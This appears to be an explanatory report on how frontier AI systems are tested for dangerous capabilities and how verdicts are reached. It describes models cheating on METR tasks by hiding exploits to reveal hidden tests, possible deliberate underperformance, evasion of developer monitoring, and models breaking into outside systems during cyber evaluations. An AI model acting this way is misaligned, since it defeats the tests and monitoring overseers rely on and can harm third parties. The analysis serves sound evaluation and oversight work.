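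The screen takes days. A model can pass if it is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one that was safe with safeguards the new model will also have. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of compute, but still screen specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. An unexpectedly low score can also justify a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the system deliberately underperforming.

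Bottleneck tests take a few days to a couple of weeks, and developers often run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses. Evaluators commonly compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices do much worse on the key tasks, the evaluators conclude that the bottleneck is still there. This assumes that the danger begins only near expert level, which may not be true of every harm. Evaluators also usually test one model at a time, so they can pass two models that an attacker could combine, one good at generating ideas and the other at carrying them out.

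Threat simulations need so many people and so much time that the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models. This is practical, but it means the most realistic evidence often comes from an older model. Such evidence can be out of date by the time it is published, as RAND's cyber trial showed.

Developers don't always follow the stages in order. They may run a simulation early, for example, to check that the experts identified the right bottleneck. They also release some models in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, some weeks before the planned general release. Before the general release, OpenAI combined large-scale automated testing with red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. A limited release works best against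 harms that grow gradually, because the developer can still change course, and is much less useful against sudden, severe harm.

### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose an evaluator has 100 systems, 10 of which are dangerous. The screen flags 95% of the dangerous systems and 30% of the safe ones. An expert test, which costs far more, flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones.

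The screen sends 9.5 dangerous systems and 27 safe ones on to the expert test, 36.5 in total. The fractions are averages over many such groups. The expert test then flags 9.5 × 0.9 = 8.55 of the dangerous systems and 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 of the safe ones. The last column of the table shows the results if the evaluator uses some of the savings to run a second expert test on every system that the first one clears.

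| | Expert test alone | Screen, then expert test | Screen, then up to two expert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems caught (of 10) | 9 | 8.55 | 9.4 |
| Safe systems wrongly flagged (of 90) | 4.5 | 1.35 | 2.6 |
| Expert tests used | 100 | 36.5 | 63 |

Adding the screen cuts the number of expert tests by almost two thirds and avoids about three false alarms, but it lets through an extra 0.45 dangerous systems. With the second expert test, the sequence needs fewer expert tests, raises fewer false alarms and lets through fewer dangerous systems than the expert test alone, at least in theory.

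The screen has to be sensitive because no later stage can correct it if it clears a dangerous system. Flagging a safe system wastes one expert test, but that test will probably correct the mistake. A stricter screen might flag only 10% of the safe systems but also only 70% of the dangerous ones. The evaluator would then need just 16 expert tests, but the sequence would catch only 6.3 of the 10 dangerous systems. Even a perfect expert test would catch no more than seven.

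A flag is more reliable when dangerous systems are more common. In the example, about 86% of the systems that both tests flag are dangerous. If only one system in 100 were dangerous, the same tests would give a figure of about 37%.

### When both tests have the same weakness

These calculations multiply the rates, which is correct only if the errors are independent. The expert test must be as likely to catch a dangerous system that the screen missed as one that the screen flagged. That is unlikely when one team runs both tests with the same harness, token limit and methods of getting past refusals.

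Overlapping errors weaken the second expert test most. If the first test missed a dangerous system because the harness was poor, a second test with the same harness will probably miss it too. In the worst case, the number of dangerous systems caught stays at 8.55 instead of rising to 9.4. If both tests include questions that leaked into the training data, a safe system may also look dangerous on both, and the sequence could wrongly flag as many as 4.5 safe systems instead of 1.35.

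Overlap can raise the number of dangerous systems caught. If the expert test would also have missed every dangerous system that the screen misses, the sequence catches 9 systems instead of 8.55. But this holds only if the rates of 95% and 90% are right, and evaluators can measure those rates only on systems whose abilities they know how to draw out. Suppose 2 of the 10 dangerous systems show their ability only with a harness that neither test uses. Both tests miss them, and the sequence catches 8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 6.84 systems. Comparing the two tests wouldn't expose the problem, because both would rate those 2 systems safe.

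Having a different team run the later stage with a different harness makes the stages less likely to share errors. Evaluators learn more by putting a reference model with the dangerous capability through the whole sequence than by spot-checking systems that the screen has cleared, since only about one in 127 of the cleared systems in the example is dangerous.

### How weak tests at the severe end delay detection

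A set of tests can be good at detecting moderate danger but poor at detecting severe danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this situation mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place tests on a single scale, ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. Each level has a detection rate, which is high where there are many good tests. A system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects, so in this model the estimate can be too low but never too high.

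If the system's true level is y*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y*

where r(u) is the detection rate at level u. This is the probability that every test between y and y* misses. If the rate is a constant k, it is simply e^(−k(y* − y)).

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and new systems rise by one level per time step. With a constant detection rate of 0.5, the chance that the tests haven't revealed the crossing by level 7 is e^(−0.5 × 2), or 37%. By level 10 it is 8%. Each test above the threshold gives the evaluator another chance to notice that systems have crossed it.

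If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from 8% to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. The time the evaluator needs for a 50% chance of noticing the crossing also rises, from 1.4 steps after it happens to 2.9.

Bova and colleagues report that the average detection delay falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the severe tests get weaker. This drop can mislead because the average counts only the cases in which the tests eventually reveal the crossing, and many of the late detections have become misses.

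Putting all the effort into severe tests doesn't work either. If the tests are weak up to level 6 and strong only above it, detection comes about one step later than with strong tests just past the threshold, and decision-makers get little warning that systems are approaching it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current capability level and tests for more severe dangers.

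The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers could not work out detection rates for real test suites. The model also assumes that misses at different levels are independent. They would not be independent if a system deliberately underperformed on every test, so adding more tests of the same kind would help much less than the formula implies.

Even so, severe tests are scarce. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because several of the most informative long tasks then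 had no data. METR considered none of these figures robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### METR's 2024 protocol and what followed

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for evaluating risks from AI systems acting on their own, an early attempt to turn a test score into a decision. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the protocol in about a month for a few million dollars.

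The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers times four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total L, then converts it into a "horizon" of 4^L/60 hours. For example, success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five easiest levels, and zero on the rest, add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. (This score isn't the same as the 50% time horizon that METR introduced later.)

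METR thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. It intended the protocol only as a cautious early warning. A developer whose model reached the level of concern would often do best to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. But METR recognized that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wanted. The obvious remedy is to design the next stage, including its pass mark, before anyone sees the result of the screen.

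The one-hour limit is no longer much use as a screen, since every leading model would almost certainly exceed it. METR still evaluates individual models, but it has added periodic assessments of the risk that each company might lose control of its AI systems, which it announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up its research.

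One reason for the change is that tests before release can't answer some important questions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explained that such tests can't confirm that a model isn't simply learning to evade the developer's monitoring. Confirming this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

However, evaluators who are given access may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

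### Acting before the threshold

A developer that waits for a system to reach the danger threshold will usually act too late, because capability may rise before the next test and safeguards take time to install. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, which sets the level for action below the threshold. METR's allowance for a fourfold scale-up was one such margin.

The size of the margin depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every four months. The developer tests every four months and needs another two to complete the tests and install safeguards, so six months could pass between a clean result and having safeguards in place. In that time the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The developer should therefore act when the horizon reaches 16/2.8, or about 5.7 hours.

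If progress became twice as fast, the horizon would grow eightfold in six months, and the developer would have to act at a horizon of 2 hours. To keep the old level, it would have to cut the six months to three. This concern is realistic, since Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung*, a German radio report on METR's assessment of Anthropic, says the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier.

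The margin should also allow for measurement error. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends matching the margin to the likely error and making it larger where the possible harm is more severe. If the test in the example could underestimate the horizon by a factor of two, the level for action would fall from 5.7 hours to 2.8.

Margins burden developers with safeguards for systems that are not yet dangerous, and developers may come to regard the early warning as a formality. Margins also work only if someone notices in time that a system has crossed the lower level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November,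 nearly four months later. With horizons doubling every four months, that delay would use up most of a twofold margin.

### When to test again

A retest can follow a fixed period, a set increase in training compute or an observed change in the system. Each trigger misses something that another would catch.

The simplest way to decide when to repeat the tests is to set a fixed schedule. This also ensures retesting after changes outside the developer's control, such as better harnesses and cheaper computing, even if nobody has noticed them. But a six-month interval can be reasonable one year and far too long the next.

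Compute triggers tie the timing of tests to the developer's own training. In its 2024 protocol, METR considered testing after every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A safety margin for a fourfold increase would then cover two doublings, so one late test wouldn't be disastrous. But a compute trigger doesn't prompt a new test when a finished model gets a better harness or a larger inference budget.

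Observed changes in a model are the most direct reason to test it further. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who track benchmark scores and perplexity during training, then test more thoroughly after an unusual jump. METR used a similar approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5, partly because the model's estimated 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend. METR also found no critical changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in its environment.

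This trigger can miss gradual improvement. Suppose a 50% jump in score triggers a full test, and each new model scores 20% higher than the last. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, no model triggers a full test. If the developer instead compares each model with the last one that had a full test, the third new model triggers another, because its score is about 73% higher (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

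It is probably best to retest at whichever trigger comes first, starting with the screen so that most retests take little effort. The schedule should also start when staff begin using a model, not when the public does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Thieves could steal a model during such a period, and a model able to act on its own could do harm without being released.

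The threat from a model can change after release even if the model stays the same, for example because a skilled new group of attackers appears or someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues point out that an evaluator can often combine the old capability results with the new information about the threat instead of repeating the tests. New tests are necessary when the system has become more capable, for example through a better harness. To save money, they suggest grouping older models that are likely to respond to the improvement in the same way and testing one from each group, though nobody has yet shown how well such groupings work.

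### Harm caused by the tests themselves

Realistic tests can harm outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR published an independent investigation of the incident in August 2026. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, and suspended external cyber evaluations.

Staging reduces this hazard by less than it reduces the number of tests. In the example with 100 systems, the screen cuts the number of expert tests from 100 to 36.5, but experts still test 9.5 of the 10 dangerous systems. The later stages also tend to give a system more tools and fewer safeguards. An evaluator should therefore use the screen's results to decide how strictly to isolate each system, and check that isolation before the realistic tests begin.

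Suspending the tests is sometimes the right response to an incident, but it delays retests. If the models keep improving, the developer needs a larger safety margin until testing resumes.

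## Reaching a verdict from mixed or uncertain results

Two evaluators can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a system is dangerous, because they use different rules to turn scores into a verdict.

### Four decision rules

Suppose the danger threshold is a 20% success rate at breaking into small company networks. An evaluator gives a system 20 runs on each of four simulated networks. The system succeeds twice on network A, five times on B, once on C and never on D, which is an average success rate of 10%.

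| Decision rule | Evidence used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | An average of 10% | Not dangerous |
| Upper end of the interval | A 95% interval that reaches about 27% | Dangerous |
| Any single positive test | 25% on network B | Dangerous |
| Expert judgment | All the results and the logs | Depends on the logs and the experts |

The interval reaches 27% mainly because four networks are a small sample of those an attacker might choose. If the evaluator cared only about these four, the interval would end at about 16%, and the second verdict would change to "not dangerous".

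Experts can use information that the scores leave out. They might find in the logs that four of the five successes on network B relied on a password the evaluator had left there by mistake, which would make the system look less capable. They might also find that most attempts on network D ran out of tokens, which would make the score of zero weak evidence. They would probably ask for new runs on both networks before deciding.

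OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar mistake. In one simulated attack, the model was supposed to exploit faulty encryption, but it instead recovered the password from messages sent to a logging service. After OpenAI blocked that route and reran the test, the model found the intended flaw.

When a verdict depends on expert judgment, someone who wants to release a system can find a reason to discount almost any inconvenient result. Evaluators can limit this by writing down, before the test, what would justify discarding a run.

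### False alarms from many tests

The more tests an evaluator runs, the more likely at least one will wrongly flag a safe system. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Even four tests can easily produce a false alarm. If a system's true success rate is 10% on each of four networks, and it gets 20 runs on each, it would reach 20% on at least one of them about 43% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is lower when tests share weaknesses. If the 20 tests always erred together, that chance would be only 5%, the same as for a single test.

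The standard correction for running many tests is to make each one stricter. With a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per test, the chance of any alarm in 20 tests falls to about 5%. But a one-sided test that used to catch a dangerous system 80% of the time would now catch it only about 37% of the time.

It is usually better to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh runs. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a dangerous system, requiring two alarms reduces those chances to 0.25% (0.05²) and 64% (0.8²). The developer can apply temporary safeguards while waiting for the second result. Repeating the test won't correct a fault that affects every run, such as a misplaced password, so someone should also read the logs.

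### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon varied widely because the model often cheated, more than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

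The last column of the table applies a hypothetical danger threshold of 40 hours to the three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict on the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not dangerous |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Dangerous |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Dangerous |

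Suppose a model cheats in eight of ten runs on a single task and makes an honest attempt in the other two, one of which succeeds. Its success rate is 10% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs, and 90% if they count cheating as success.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Discarding runs that involve cheating can also skew the result, because it removes the most evidence from the tasks on which the model cheats most. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these included several long tasks.

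METR considered none of the figures robust because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. It also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. The highest estimate was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the lowest estimate is inconclusive, because its interval extends to about 40 hours, right at the hypothetical threshold.

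METR still reached a verdict by applying expert judgment to other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and therefore didn't believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, and some of the scores came from the company under assessment.

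METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Averaging results across both kinds of task would hide this difference, which matters for a threshold on automated research because research needs both skills.

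### Precautionary classification

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a dangerous system before they know whether a model has crossed the capability threshold that requires them. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft by sophisticated non-state attackers, to Claude Opus 4. The company's policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

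When it announced the decision, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not. In a longer report, Anthropic explained that Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, so it could no longer rule out the need. It added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

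In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it was. OpenAI uses three tests: professional capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on web applications (CVE-Bench) and attacks on simulated networks (Cyber Range). It considers excelling on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

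Requiring every test to be positive leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. A dangerous model with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests would fail at least one, and so be missed, 27% of the time. Lenient tests make misses less likely. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if at least one of 16 runs succeeds, so a model with only a 5% success rate per run would have a 56% chance of passing.

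The change in rating between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex may have depended partly on a small difference in test scores. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, and it measures consistency with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three runs in 102, which chance could easily produce. The gap was much larger on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

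Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks but solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, which require planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model's High rating as "a conservative deployment posture", which fits these mixed results.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model with stronger safeguards.

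OpenAI's evidence came mainly from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests developing attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In the expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

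Finding and exploiting unknown flaws is much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because it is what the threshold describes. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the announcement gives few examples. The announcement also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than the threshold's "without human intervention". A reader can't tell from this summary how much help the experts gave.

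OpenAI has since given the Critical rating to more models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers on 5 November and that its researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the system card in which OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

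Astra's classification began as a precaution, and 25 days of further testing confirmed it. It is less clear whether GPT-5.3-Codex's classification was confirmed, because in September OpenAI still referred to it as a model it had "treated as" High.

### The cost of each error

A miss leaves a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm imposes safeguards on a system that doesn't need them. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers say access limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

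Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. A developer who adds the safeguards makes an error only if the system is safe, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). A developer who doesn't add them faces an expected cost of p × C(miss). Adding them is therefore better when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

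Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million in delays and lost work. If the system is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards creates a 1% chance of an attack that causes $95 billion in damage, an expected cost of $950 million. The developer should use the safeguards when p, the probability that the system is dangerous, exceeds 50/(50 + 950), or 5%.

The invented system has an average success rate of 10%, and a rough calculation gives about an 8% probability that its true average on similar networks exceeds 20%. The developer should therefore add the safeguards, even though the best estimate is only half the 20% threshold. Because there is about a 92% chance that the safeguards, which cost $50 million, are unnecessary, a perfect further test would be worth up to $46 million (0.92 × $50 million). Building more simulated networks would probably be a good investment.

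The calculation assumes that safeguards prevent all the damage. If they prevented half of it, C(miss) would fall to $475 million and the cutoff would rise to about 9.5%. The 8% figure assumes that all success rates seemed equally likely before the test.

Under the same assumption, the other decision rules imply how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Someone who follows the best estimate acts when danger is more likely than not, which makes sense if the two errors are equally bad. Someone who uses the upper end of a 95% interval acts when the probability of danger exceeds about 2.5%, as if a miss were 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

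### Whether precaution weakens the category

A developer who labels systems "dangerous" even when the probability of danger is low will apply the label to many safe systems. If the labeled systems have a 20% chance of being dangerous on average, about four out of five are safe. Customers and officials may then stop taking the label seriously and give a real danger too little attention.

People can quickly lose the distinction between "dangerous" and "possibly dangerous". Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the company said in its announcement that the evidence was not definitive. A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how reaching ASL-3 differed from treating a model as if it had reached it. If the safeguards are the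 same either way, the developer may have little reason to find out whether the model has reached the level.

The main argument for precaution is that a developer can loosen a filter later but can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack. Anthropic adds that applying its ASL-3 protections early let it test and refine them before it needed them. Its filters targeted a narrow class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, so a false alarm would have had little effect on most users.

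Applying safeguards as a precaution is the better policy when they are narrow and the possible harm is severe. The case for it is weaker when the safeguards keep a useful tool from defenders while attackers have alternatives. In both cases, the developer can keep the category meaningful by publishing whether a system met the threshold or only couldn't be ruled out, and by setting a date for resolving the question.

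### Developers as judges of their own systems

The error-cost rule gives a different answer if the decision-maker bears only some of the costs. In the earlier example, a developer pays the full $50 million for a false alarm. If it would bear only $50 million of the $950 million expected cost of a miss, its cutoff is 50%, compared with 5% for society. Even an honest developer might therefore release a system that the public would want restricted.

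Company policies do little to correct this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Seven developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

Developers also have the best access to the evidence, and the precautionary ratings show that they don't always choose the least restrictive answer. Outside evaluators can check developers' conclusions, but usually under conditions the developers set. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

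A verdict can depend heavily on the decision rule and who applies it, as a dispute over Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress shows. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused about 80% of the acceleration.

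The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a narrower estimate from the same investigation. Benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The best estimate is just below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is well above it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold "has already been crossed".

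Anthropic could have been right in August and still been above the threshold by October. The redactions in METR's report make this hard for outsiders to judge. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it might have disagreed.

### Checklist for reading a published verdict

The questions below apply to any verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The right-hand column uses GPT-5.3-Codex as an example.

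| Item | Question to ask | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Is the tested system the one people will use, or a stronger version? | Irregular tested a near-final version, with web search and very high reasoning effort |
| Budget | Could a plausible attacker afford more tokens, time or attempts? | Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge |
| Tasks | How many separate tasks are there, and how closely do they match the harm? | 15 network scenarios and 34 web-application challenges, among others |
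| Runs | How many runs did each task get, and what counted as a pass? | One success in 16 runs passed a network scenario |
| Interval | How uncertain is the score, and does the interval include the threshold? | 12 of 15 scenarios gives a rough 95% interval of 52% to 96% |
| Scenarios | Which actors, defences and obstacles are missing? | The simulated networks were less well defended than a hardened target |
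| Exclusions | Which runs or tasks did the evaluator drop, and would including them change the verdict? | OpenAI left out six CVE-Bench challenges because of technical problems |
| Decision rule | Did the evaluator choose the rule before seeing the results, and which error does it favour? | Passing all three tests led to a precautionary High rating |
| Decider | Who made the decision, what did they stand to gain, and could anyone overrule them? | OpenAI rated its own model |
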